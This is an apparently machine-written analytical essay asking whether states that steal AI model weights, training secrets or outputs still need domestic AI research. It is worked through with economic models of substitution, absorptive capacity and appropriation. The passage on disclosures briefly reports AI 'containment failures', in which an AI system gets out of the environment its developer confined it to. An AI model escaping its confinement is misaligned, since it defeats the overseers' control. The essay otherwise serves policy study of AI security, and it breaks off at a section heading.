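# Absorptive capacity and the theft of AI technology: does stealing replace domestic research or depend on it?

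## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and what the dispute is about

Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise, understand and apply knowledge from outside. Economists apply the term mostly to firms, and they hold that a firm builds this ability largely through its own earlier research. The idea is relevant to a dispute over whether a state that can steal AI technology from the leading companies still needs domestic AI research. Domestic research here means a state's public and private AI research and development, along with the people and experience that the work builds up. One camp expects theft to replace this research, while the other expects theft to yield little without it. The answer depends a good deal on what the thief takes.

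### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Most frontier models are large language models, which read and write text and computer code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, names three main inputs to modern AI: compute, meaning the chips and machine time needed to train or run models; data, much of it text from the public internet; and algorithms, the methods that turn compute and data into a working system.

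Developers start with research, which is expensive. Staff try new designs and training methods, often on small models, and keep the few that help. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to Congress from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Mahmood (2026) says many frontier developers use "the vast majority" of their computing power for research and experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Those servers did other work too, so comparing the two figures does not measure the cost of research, but it gives some idea of how much a developer can spend beyond the final training run.

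A thief could take algorithmic secrets from this stage, which are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. Examples include a new network design, a better way of cleaning data, or a trick for running a finished model faster. These secrets are valuable because they save compute. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The secrets range in length from a few spoken sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. They are held in software, internal documents and people's heads, so a rival can also get them by recruiting an employee as a spy or, often legally, by hiring one away with a better salary.

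Training comes next. A model is a very long calculation whose results depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. The developer's training code runs text through the model, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the weights hold most of what the model can do. The developer then trains the model further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights towards the answers they prefer. At this point a thief could take the training code, the collected data or the weights, which for a frontier model are a file of a terabyte or more.

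Finally, the developer runs the model for users. Serving code, which can also be stolen, spreads the weights over many chips in a data centre and answers requests that arrive over the network. Customers receive only the model's outputs, never the weights, but a developer can train another model on those outputs. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* explains that in this practice, called distillation, a weaker model is usually trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale since 2024.

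A thief can copy weights, code and documents without removing the originals. Compute is the exception because it comes from the physical hardware in a data centre.

### Finished products and knowledge

The weights are a finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights*, an earlier RAND study (2024), compares making them with using them. Making GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated thousands of years of graphics-chip time and a reported $78 million, as well as data and algorithmic advances. Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture (the structure of the calculation that the numbers fit into), which a thief might work out from the weights, and compute to run the model. Running it cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so $78 million would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens. The figures are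 old, but weights attract so much worry because they are so much harder to make than to use.

Stealing an AI model does not teach the thief how to make the next one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he describes as hasty, Banerjee expects stolen weights to reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer built the model.

Algorithmic secrets and the people who know them are sources of knowledge. Nobody can run or query this knowledge as they could a model, but a developer can apply a good training method to every model it builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A state that had stolen the technique before its inventors published it would have gained no model, but it could have improved any language model it was able to train, in that generation and the following ones. A training recipe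 is useful only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

Code and outputs fall somewhere in between. Serving code is close to a product for a thief whose machines resemble the victim's. Training code is partly a tool and partly a written record of what the developer learned. Outputs are raw material that the thief still has to train a model on.

Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, partly for AI research, which blurs the line between product and knowledge. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its owner's research five times as fast. He considers this the case in which stealing weights would benefit a thief most, because a lagging country could run the model in its own laboratories and leap ahead. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also argues that the real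 danger to the American lead lies in unreleased models. If they are right, a thief of weights might get a product that produces knowledge, but would still need a research programme for the model to speed up, unless the model could do the whole job alone.

### Two intuitions

On one view, a state that can steal AI models will do less research of its own, because theft is a cheaper way to get the same technology. Mahmood, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that Chinese models trail the frontier by seven months on average. Suppose a state with that lag could copy each new American model soon after the developer finished training it. Its own laboratories would then cost billions and deliver, months late, something it already had. It would seem sensible to close them or let them shrink, and to spend the money on espionage and on data centres to run the stolen models.

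A state that let its laboratories decline years ago might pull off the same theft. It would have the file, but few people in the country would ever have run a model of that size. After some months they would get it working, slowly, on chips the original engineers never had in mind. The army would want a version adapted to its own equipment and language, but nobody would be sure what data to train it on or how to tell whether the new version was better. The training recipe the spies also stole would refer throughout to tools that exist only inside the company it came from, and when a run failed, no one could say why. A year later the leading models would have improved, and the state would need another theft just to regain its relative position. On this view, the state would have needed working laboratories for the theft to be worthwhile.

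The view that theft replaces domestic research is most convincing for model weights, which RAND considers "eminently feasible" to exploit once an attacker has them. The more a stolen asset resembles knowledge, the stronger the case that using it depends on domestic research. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who stole documents on how the company runs its AI data centres, told a Chinese chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mahmood. Much of the dispute is about whether that step is as simple as he implied.

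### What hangs on the answer

Whether theft can replace domestic research determines which states gain from stealing AI technology. RAND repeats an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations, but the country has no frontier AI developer. If stolen technology works without domestic research, a country like that stands to gain enormously, provided it can get the chips. If it does not, the main beneficiaries are states that already have strong laboratories, above all China.

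The answer also affects what better security at the leading laboratories would do to a rival. If the rival has neglected its own research because it could steal, securing the model weights removes the reason for that neglect, and the rival may start to rebuild. It would be weaker for a while, and then perhaps a more serious competitor than before. If instead the rival's researchers depend on stolen material for their work, better security slows them down. People who argue for tighter security usually have this second effect in mind, but the first deserves more attention.

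The dispute is also about how long a stolen advantage lasts. If a state seven months behind the frontier steals the best weights in existence, it catches up at once. If it then does no research and the frontier advances steadily, it will be seven months behind again after seven months, and will fall another month behind with each month that follows. A state that learns enough from the theft to keep up with the frontier closes the gap for good. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put algorithmic improvement at about threefold a year and growth in frontier training compute at about fivefold, which together make roughly a fifteenfold gain each year, or nearly fivefold in seven months. A thief that does no research also loses its lead over other followers, because the price of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of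 AI Counterproliferation*.

### The threat to weights and the public record

Security specialists take seriously the possibility that states will steal model weights. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five levels of capability, with well-funded state operations at the top. The experts agreed much more about what weak attackers could do than about what the strongest could, so the assessment is least certain for the state operations that matter most. RAND also defined five levels of security, one for each level of attacker. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, places frontier companies at roughly the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders but not a determined state.

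*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all of them. This is evidence about what players expect and about a game whose rules allow theft, not about what states do.

What states have actually done is much harder to establish. As of early December 2026, press coverage and company disclosures contain no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. The known incidents are of other kinds:

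- **Leaked weights.** RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked beyond recall. It cites a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither is a known state theft.
- **Stolen secrets.** In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, to the benefit of two Chinese companies that he secretly worked for, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026) reports. The Justice Department called it the first successful prosecution over AI theft by China, according to The Washington Times (2026). Ding took thousands of pages of documents.
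- **Access and exposed code.** *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system, an unauthorised group's use of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and Anthropic's accidental exposure of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.
- **Data from a supplier.** Criminals who broke into the AI infrastructure company Fireworks in October 2026 took datasets and other AI-related data, as Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports.

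Google said in February 2026 that it had seen more attempts to extract its models' abilities through ordinary access, but no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced hacking groups it tracks, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

Mahmood told Congress that insiders think states already steal frontier weights regularly. The claim comes from a 2025 report by the advisory firm Gladstone AI, which relays beliefs within the industry and offers no public proof. The absence of a public copy is also very weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a thief has good reason to run a stolen model quietly. Yet the Washington Times (2024) carried a second-hand account, also from Gladstone, of a laboratory security official who saw no cause for concern because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's work.

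The companies' silence is also weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. KQED reports that companies are not required to publicly disclose containment failures, in which an AI system gets out of the environment its developer confined it to, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed any. A company whose weights were stolen might not know, or might prefer not to disclose it. So nobody outside the intelligence services can identify a state that obtained frontier weights and check whether its laboratories grew or shrank afterwards.

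## What it means for theft to substitute for research or complement it

People who argue about stolen technology use "substitute" and "complement" to make several different claims. One person may call theft a complement to research because a good laboratory gets more out of a stolen model, while another may call it a substitute because a state that can steal will spend less on laboratories. Both claims can be true of the same state at the same time.

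Let R be the amount of domestic research, S the amount of stolen technology, and F(R, S) the capability a state gets from the two together. If a unit of research costs 1, let p be the price of theft, meaning what the state must spend on hackers, spies and bribes to get one more unit of S. Better security at the victim raises p. Treating S as a continuous quantity is a simplification, since a thief either has a set of model weights or does not.

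### Three claims

Research and stolen technology are *complements in use* if more domestic research makes a given piece of stolen technology yield more capability. For example, the same stolen training code might add 10 points of capability in a country with a small laboratory and 30 in a country with a large one. Formally, the gain from theft grows with R, which means that the cross-partial derivative ∂²F/∂R∂S is positive if F is smooth. The derivative is negative where research and theft deliver the same thing, as when a state gains little by stealing a training trick that its researchers would have found next month.

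*Complements in spending* describes what the state chooses to do. Let p be the price of theft and R* the amount of research that serves the state best at that price. Theft and research are complements in spending if R* rises when theft becomes cheaper (dR*/dp < 0), and substitutes in spending if R* falls (dR*/dp > 0). Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, traces both kinds of complement, which economists call q-complements (for quantity) and p-complements (for price), through a century of economics. He calls the price-based terms "behavioural labels rather than technical ones" because they depend on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve as well as on the technology.

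*Required research* is the minimum domestic research, R̄, below which stolen technology yields nothing: F(R, S) = 0 whenever R < R̄, however large S is, or F(R, S) = F(R, 0) if research gives the state some capability without theft. A milder version has no minimum above zero. In *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, a model of two competing firms, Grünfeld (2001) lets a firm absorb a share ax/(1 + ax) of its rival's results, where x is the firm's own research and a measures how much that research helps it learn. With a = 1, a firm that does no research learns nothing, one unit of research lets it absorb half of its rival's results, and three units let it absorb three quarters. He also allows for knowledge that arrives without effort, which economists in this field call "manna from heaven".

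Most statistical evidence bears on complements in use. Researchers multiply a firm's own R&D by its rivals' R&D and check whether the product of the two helps explain the firm's results. *R&D/Returns Causality*, an article in a management journal, reports that it usually does. The article also notes that it is hard to see what a firm that does half of its industry's research could learn from rivals that each do a twentieth. Perhaps the firms that do a lot of research are simply better at it. Even if the tests are right, the usual advice that firms should invest more in R&D to gain more from other people's may not follow, because complementarity in use does not always justify more spending.

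### Cheaper theft on a fixed budget

The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. A state has a fixed budget of 200 to divide between research and theft. A unit of research always costs 1, so R is also the amount the state spends on research. The price of theft starts at 1 and falls to 1/4.

Suppose that capability follows a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, with equal weights:

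F(R, S) = (½R^ρ + ½S^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If theft becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to research, the state raises the ratio of S to R by about σ per cent. When σ is near zero, research and theft must be combined in nearly fixed proportions. When σ is very large, either can replace the other almost perfectly. The example uses σ = 2 (ρ = ½), σ = 1 (the limit as ρ approaches 0, where F is the square root of RS) and σ = ½ (ρ = −1). The cross-partial derivative of this function is the marginal product of R times the marginal product of S, divided by σF. It is positive in all three cases, so research makes stolen technology more useful in each.

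When both prices are 1, the state splits its budget evenly, with 100 for research and 100 for theft, and gets a capability of 100. When the price of theft falls to 1/4, the state does best by splitting its budget so that the last unit of money adds the same capability whether it goes to theft or research. For a CES function, this gives S/R = (1/p)^σ = 4^σ. A unit of S now costs a quarter as much as a unit of R, so the ratio of theft spending to research spending is 4^σ/4.

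- With σ = 2 the ratio is 4. The state spends 160 on theft and 40 on research.
- With σ = 1 the ratio is 1, and research stays at 100.
- With σ = ½ the ratio is ½. Theft gets about 67 and research about 133.

When σ is 2, the state cuts research even though research improves the stolen technology. If it kept spending 100 on research and 100 on theft, it would have 400 units of stolen technology instead of 100, and one more unit of research would add 0.75 to capability, up from 0.5. Theft would therefore have made research more productive. But one more unit spent on theft would add 1.5, so the state does better by moving money from research to theft. When σ is ½, one more unit spent on research would add 1.28 and one more spent on theft would add 0.32, so the state moves money from theft to research. Evidence that good laboratories get more out of stolen technology therefore does not show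 that a state that steals will keep its laboratories.

A state may need some research to use what it steals and still cut research when theft becomes easier. The function so far does not require any research. With σ = 2, a state that does none still gets a capability of S/4, and Stern gives the general rule that neither input is essential when the elasticity is above 1. Replacing R with R − 50 in the function adds a minimum, because the first 50 units of research then only make theft usable. With σ = 2 and the same budget, the state would spend 125 on research when theft costs 1 and 80 when it costs 1/4, a cut of more than a third.

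The minimum also makes the relation between theft and research asymmetric. With σ = 1, research stays at 125 when theft becomes cheaper. But if the price of research doubled, perhaps because of export controls on chips, spending on theft would fall from 75 to 50, since the compulsory 50 units of research would take half the budget. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) gives the general reason, which is that responses to price include the effect of being richer or poorer, so they need not be the same in both directions. Evidence that cheaper theft leaves research unchanged therefore doesn't show that more expensive research would leave theft unchanged.

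### When the budget can grow

Now suppose the state can spend as much as it likes, provided the spending pays. It values capability at 40R^(1/4)S^(1/4) and subtracts its costs, R + pS. This is the σ = 1 case again, with value equal to 40 times the square root of capability, so each extra unit of capability is worth less than the one before.

The state expands each activity until one more unit brings in what it costs. For research this means 10R^(−3/4)S^(1/4) = 1, and for theft 10R^(1/4)S^(−3/4) = p. Dividing the first equation by the second gives S = R/p, and putting this into the first gives R = 100/√p. At a price of 1, the state spends 100 on research and 100 on theft, as before. At a price of 1/4, research doubles to 200. The state also buys 800 units of stolen technology for 200, so its total spending rises to 400.

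With the same function and the budget fixed at 200, research stayed at 100. Another unit of research would have brought in about 1.41 for a cost of 1, but the state had no money left for it.

A government might also have a fixed target, such as matching a rival's present capability as cheaply as possible. Economists call substitution at constant output net substitution, and Stern notes that the result is always the same when there are only two inputs. The inputs are complements in use, and they are substitutes in spending unless they cannot replace each other at all. The table below shows how research spending changes from a starting value of 100 when theft becomes four times cheaper.

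| Elasticity of substitution | Fixed target (capability of 100) | Fixed budget (200) | Free budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 75 | 133 | 237 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 34 |

The assumption about the budget matters about as much as the technology does. When σ is 1, the state halves its research, leaves it unchanged or doubles it, depending only on what limits its spending.

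The last row shows that a free budget does not guarantee more research. When σ is 3, research still makes stolen technology yield more capability, but cheap theft already provides so much capability that any extra is worth little. Research and theft are then complements in producing capability but substitutes in producing value. *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024) explains that this is possible because the definition based on cross-effects applies to any function, and two inputs can be complements in one function and substitutes in another. The function that matters for spending is the one the state maximises. Quah (2003), in *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions*, describes a firm that faces a cap on one input but no overall budget. If the cross-derivatives of its production function are positive, loosening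 the cap raises its use of every input. For a thief, the cap might be whatever the victim's security lets through. Quah adds that the standard result does not carry over in any obvious way to someone with a fixed budget, such as a consumer whose income rises.

### Why the two literatures disagree

Economists who study appropriation, meaning the taking of what others have produced, usually assume a fixed amount of time or resources that can go to either taking or producing. In the guns-and-butter model in *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2007), each side divides a given resource between weapons and production. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2026), people likewise produce with whatever resources they have not spent on weapons. In *Inventing or Spying* (Cozzi 2001), which comes closest to the theft of technology, research workers divide their time between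 creating ideas and searching for other people's. In all three, each extra hour or unit of resources spent on taking leaves one less for producing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a simpler contest in which no budget limits spending on weapons, but the prize already exists, so there is no production for the weapons to crowd out.

Theorists of absorptive capacity assume that a firm can expand its research whenever the profit justifies the cost, as Cohen and Levinthal did in the 1989 model that made the idea famous. This assumption helps explain why they can find cases where access to outside knowledge leads to more research, while appropriation theorists find that appropriation crowds out production. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the models' starting assumptions rather than from claims about how stolen technology works.

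In Grünfeld's model, two firms have no fixed budget, and their own research improves their ability to learn from each other. He still finds that this learning effect can reduce research. A firm that learns well from its rival gives the rival a reason to do less research, which leaves less to learn. The learning effect raises research only if the effect is weak or the market is small.

A large country that steals AI technology is unlikely to face a strict cap on research money, because its government can take money from roads or tanks. But it cannot produce experienced AI researchers within a year by paying for them. Trouvain (2023), in *Technology Adoption, Innovation, and Inequality in a Global World*, studies a similar conflict in the legal economy. In his model, invention and adoption encourage each other, since an invention earns money only once someone adopts it, but both need the same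 scarce skilled workers. In a closed economy, the encouragement outweighs the competition for workers, and the two rise together. When a rich country opens up to emerging markets, its skilled workers move into invention, and adoption at home stalls.

Theft could crowd out a state's own research if the people who adapt a stolen model would otherwise have been building the next one. This would then be more likely in the first year or two than over a decade, which gives the state time to train more people.

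### Engineers without researchers

A state might have plenty of good software engineers, trained in its banks and telephone companies, but no AI research. If it steals a model's weights and serving code, its engineers could have the model running after some months of work. Capability then depends on a third input, engineering (E). The stolen files are useless without E and become more useful as E increases, but domestic research contributes nothing because the state has none.

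This state needs engineering, but not research, to use what it steals. It has some absorptive capacity, yet theft has still replaced research. Evidence that a thief had to hire a thousand engineers therefore does not show that it needs laboratories. Spending figures could also mislead. When output is fixed and there are only two inputs, they must be substitutes if they can replace each other at all, but with three inputs some pairs can be complements. Cheaper theft could lead the state to spend more on engineers and less on researchers, and a budget that counts both as "AI development" might hardly change.

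Where the engineers come from complicates the case. If only people who have helped train a very large model can run one, the state still needs laboratories to produce them. Engineers count as part of domestic research if the state would not have had them without its laboratories, so those from the telephone company do not count.

### Research done in the past

A state may also have needed research once but be able to manage without it now, because its people do not immediately lose what they learned when a laboratory closes. To account for this, let K be the stock of knowledge and experience from past research, and let the minimum apply to K instead of to this year's research.

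Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stock K starts at 100, theft works only if K is at least 50, and the state loses a fifth of its stock every year as people retire, emigrate or fall out of date. If the state closes all its laboratories, K falls to 80, then 64, then 51, then 41, so theft works for three years and fails in the fourth. If the minimum rises by 10 per cent a year because frontier systems become harder to understand, theft fails in the third year. With a constant minimum, the state could have kept stealing indefinitely by doing 10 units of research a year, enough to replace the annual loss from a stock of 50.

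If a state cut its research to nothing and could still use what it stole during the first two years, theft might have replaced research, or the state's engineers might still be relying on what they had learned from past research. Distinguishing between these explanations would take several more years of data or a direct measure of what the engineers still knew.

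## Models in which taking is an alternative to producing

In 1906 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to the "appropriation of goods produced by others". Economists have since built mathematical models of that choice. These models are the best theoretical support for the view that a state able to steal AI technology will neglect its own research, although most of them describe taking ordinary goods.

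### From Haavelmo to the economics of conflict

Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first model in which taking is an alternative to producing, in a 1954 book on why some countries are rich and others poor. According to the University of Oslo, Haavelmo rejected explanations such as natural resources or skill. He wanted a model in which people behave in roughly the same way everywhere, but some countries still end up much richer than others because small initial differences accumulate. He included appropriation because he thought it mattered for development, but for decades hardly anyone followed him. Moene returned to the book in *Dissimilarities in Economic Evolution* (2012) and built a development model in which people can grab as well as produce. In his model, abundant natural resources can harm growth.

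The subject revived in the late 1980s, largely through the American economists Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer compares the choice between producing and taking to a race, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping up an opponent. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) asks whether people could divide their effort between the two indefinitely without a government. He found that they could do so only if extra fighting brought sharply diminishing returns and incomes stayed above what people need to survive.

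Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that the side with the more productive resources tends to have less power, and that two sides may cooperate even when no law stops them from fighting. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguished offensive weapons from fortifications. In their model, it can happen that nobody spends anything on offensive weapons, which leaves all property secure. The counterpart in AI would be a laboratory so well protected that rival states stop trying to break in and spend the money on something else, perhaps research.

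### The guns-and-butter model

Hirshleifer presented an early form of the basic model in 1988. Two sides each have a fixed amount of a resource, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe as a mix of labour and land. A side can turn each unit into one gun or one unit of butter. Both sides want only butter, but all the butter goes into a common pool, and who gets it depends on how many guns each side has.

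Economists call the formula that turns guns into winnings a contest success function. In its most common version, the ratio form, side 1 wins with probability

p₁ = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m)

where G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' guns and m measures how much an advantage in guns counts. When m is 1, a side with 60 per cent of the guns has a 60 per cent chance of taking all the butter. The same formula can also describe a peaceful division in which that side gets 60 per cent of the butter for certain. For a side that cares only about its average winnings, the two readings come to the same thing.

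Suppose that each side has 100 units and that m is 1. Side 1 then expects to get

G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (200 − G₁ − G₂)

An extra gun raises side 1's share, on the left, and lowers the total amount of butter, on the right. Side 1 keeps adding guns until the two effects cancel out. Both sides face the same problem, so they end up with the same number of guns, G. One more gun then raises side 1's share by 1/(4G), which gains it (200 − 2G)/(4G) units of butter. Side 1 loses only half a unit in exchange, because half of the butter it gave up would have gone to side 2 anyway. Setting (200 − 2G)/(4G) equal to ½ gives G = 50.

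So each side puts half of its resources into guns. Together they produce 100 units of butter instead of 200, and each expects 50. Both would be better off with no guns, but if both disarmed, either could make a single gun and take the remaining 199 units. The waste is smaller when guns matter less. Each side puts a share m/(m + 1) of its resources into guns, which is a third when m is ½.

Now suppose one side has 140 units and the other has 60. Both still make 50 guns. The rich side makes 90 units of butter, the poor side makes 10, and each expects to end up with 50. The poor side puts five sixths of its resources into guns and the rich side little more than a third. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power.

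A difference in skill has an even stronger effect. If both sides again have 100 units, but side 1 can make four units of butter from each unit of its resource, Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas give side 1 about 42 guns and side 2 about 83. The two sides produce 250 units of butter, and side 2 expects to get two thirds of it, despite having made less than a tenth. The less productive side specialises in taking because it gives up only one unit of butter for each gun it makes, while side 1 gives up four.

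If guns stand for theft and butter for research, a state that is behind in AI, or not very good at it, gives up little research by moving its people into espionage. This formalizes the intuition that theft replaces research. The exact shares the model assigns to theft and research should not be taken as predictions about real states, because Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest success function from data.

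### An attacker that produces nothing

In the basic model, both sides attack and both risk losing their own butter. The theft of AI technology is often more one-sided. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, study a closer case, with one attacker and one defender. The attacker keeps its own butter whether it wins or loses, and takes the defender's butter only if it wins.

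Chowdhury and Topolyan find that a poor enough attacker spends all its resources on conflict. In one of their examples, the attacker has 1 unit of resources, the defender has 8, and guns cost the same for both. The attacker spends its whole unit on guns and the defender spends 2. This gives the attacker a one-in-three chance of taking the 6 units of butter that the defender makes, so it expects to gain 2 units, twice what it could have produced itself. It would spend more on guns if it had more, because a little extra spending would return a third more than it cost.

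The result depends on how few resources the attacker has. With the defender still at 8, Chowdhury and Topolyan's payoff formulas imply that the attacker produces nothing only if it has less than about 1.37 units. A richer attacker would put about 1.37 into guns and the rest into butter. Their real examples of attackers that produce nothing are bandits, mercenaries and criminal hacking groups such as Conti and DarkSide. The FARC, a Colombian guerrilla force, had more of an economy, with drug production and taxation alongside the fighting. On this reasoning, North Korea might rely entirely on stolen AI technology, but China would steal and also keep its laboratories, with fewer people in them.

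Grossman's *Inventors and Pirates* applies the same approach to ideas. Creative people become inventors or pirates, whichever pays better, and inventors divide their time between creating ideas and guarding them. θ measures how much technology and the law favour pirates. If everyone is equally talented, a fraction θ/(1 + θ) of people become pirates, and inventors spend the same fraction of their time guarding ideas. When θ is ¼, a fifth of people are pirates, inventors spend a fifth of their time guarding ideas, and the value of new ideas is 64 per cent of what it would be without piracy. When θ is 1, that value falls to 25 per cent.

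Grossman then adds a few geniuses, who are far better than other people at inventing but no better at pirating. If the geniuses are rare and talented enough, everyone else becomes a pirate. For a given average level of talent, the total value of ideas can even rise, because the people who stop inventing were the less talented inventors.

Grossman gets his result by assuming that talent makes no difference to piracy. This is reasonable for his own examples, which include books, music and imitations of original designs, because someone who prints a pirated novel does not need to know how to write one. It is much less obviously reasonable for a method of training language models, which makes it harder to apply his model to AI by treating the leading American companies as the geniuses and every other country as a potential pirate.

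Cozzi instead assumes that thieves need research skills. His spies are research workers who steal hints, meaning early ideas that their inventors have not yet fully developed or legally protected. A stolen hint must still be developed into an invention. Cozzi and Spinesi observe that ideas are much easier to steal than land or machines, and find that economies grow more slowly when their research is more exposed to theft.

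### Seizing and copying

After a foreign state copies an AI model's weights, the company that built it can still run the model and sell access to it, whereas farmers lose a harvest that an army seizes. The company may lose customers, and its government may lose a military lead. But because the company keeps the capability, it has less reason to cut back on research than a side in the guns-and-butter model, where half of whatever each side adds to the pool goes to its rival.

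In Grossman's model, pirates and the inventor split the sale value of an idea, so the pirates' gain is the inventor's loss. This makes sense for commercial rivals who sell to the same customers. It does not fit a state that wants a stolen AI model for its army or intelligence service, because the AI model's usefulness to the state does not depend on how much the owner loses. Thieves also do not need to compete over an AI model as they would over grain, because any number of states can copy the same file, although each may gain less of an advantage if the others have it too.

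Stolen AI technology is also harder to divide than a harvest. Half a harvest feeds half as many people, and they can eat it at once, but a model with half its weights missing would probably produce gibberish. The two readings of the contest success function are then no longer equivalent, because a 50 per cent chance of getting the whole file is worth a good deal, while a certain half of it may be worth nothing. Documents and training methods are easier to divide, but a share of them may still be unusable because an essential part is missing or because nobody who receives it understands it.

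Copying can be put into a model as simple as guns and butter. The following example is made up and does not come from any of the works above. A state has a fixed endowment E. It puts T into theft and gets E − T of output from its own research. The theft lets it copy a share √T/10 of a rival's output of 100. The square root means that each further unit of theft brings in less than the one before, as it would if the spies went for the easiest targets first. The state's capability is

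E − T + 10√T

One more unit of theft brings in about 5/√T and takes one unit away from research, so the state does best at T = 25. With E = 100, it keeps 75 for research, copies 50 from its rival, and ends with 125. The rival still has its 100. Their combined total rises from 200 to 225, whereas in the guns-and-butter model it fell from 200 to 100.

With E = 25, the state puts everything into theft and does no research. It ends with the 50 it copies, twice what its own laboratories could have produced. A state with E = 400 would also spend 25 on theft, but this would reduce its research by only a sixteenth.

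If theft gets harder, the state does more research. Suppose that better security halves the share that any given spending on theft yields, to √T/20. States of both sizes then cut their spending on theft from 25 to 6.25. Research rises from 75 to about 94 in the larger state and from zero to about 19 in the smaller one. The smaller state's capability still falls, from 50 to about 31.

Replacing seizure with copying removes most of the destruction in the guns-and-butter model. But with a fixed endowment, theft still crowds out research, and a small state still ends up only stealing and doing no research.

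### What the pure thief depends on

The small state in the example does so well because the 50 units it copies are worth 50 to it, as they would be to a state with excellent laboratories. The models above that produce a pure thief all rely on the premise that what is taken is worth the same to anyone. Butter is equally useful to whoever wins it, and Grossman's least talented pirate earns as much from a stolen idea as a genius would. A small endowment explains why a state would want to put everything into theft, but closing its laboratories makes sense only if it can use what it steals without them.

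The example also adds what the state copies to what it makes, as if the two never overlapped. Researchers in a strong laboratory would already know some of what the spies brought home, so the state with 100 would probably end with less than 125. This error overstates what states with good research gain from theft, while the premise about equal worth overstates the gain for states with none. It is hard to say in general which matters more.

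The premise is reasonable in many cases. It keeps the models simple enough to solve with a few lines of algebra, and a model of raids on grain stores does not need to explain how the raiders learn to use grain. The premise also fits finished goods, including some technology. A stolen shipment of chips should work in any suitable data centre. Model weights stolen with their serving code nearly fit too, if the thief is a state that has the machines and only wants to run the model unchanged. A criminal gang that plans to sell the files does not need to use them at all. The premise is less plausible when the thief takes a training method or a model that it intends to change.

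Skaperdas and Vaidya's distinction between conflict and ordinary production helps to explain why. In conflict, the parties choose costly inputs that are "adversarially combined against one another", as when two countries arm or two litigants hire lawyers. In ordinary production, people combine inputs collaboratively, and one person's work usually makes another's more useful.

Stealing technology involves both taking and producing. The thief's hackers must first get past the laboratory's security staff, and a contest success function is a natural way to describe their chances. The thief's engineers then have to work with the stolen research, much as they would with a published paper or a licensed design. At this stage the victim's research effort helps the thief, because better research gives the engineers more to build on. The guns-and-butter model covers the break-in but not the engineering,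 because it assumes that captured goods can be used without further work.

Economists who study appropriation could represent the engineering in their models. Garfinkel and Skaperdas mention more general versions of the model, including Skaperdas's own from 1992, in which the two sides' productive inputs complement each other. If making butter required something from both sides, a side that put everything into guns would have nothing to fight over, so even a very poor side would keep producing. In those versions, however, the two sides produce together before they fight over the result. A thief of technology takes research that the victim has already finished, and its own researchers start work after the theft. To capture this, the model would need another stage, in which the value of the loot depends on who has taken it.

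## Absorptive capacity as a reason to do research

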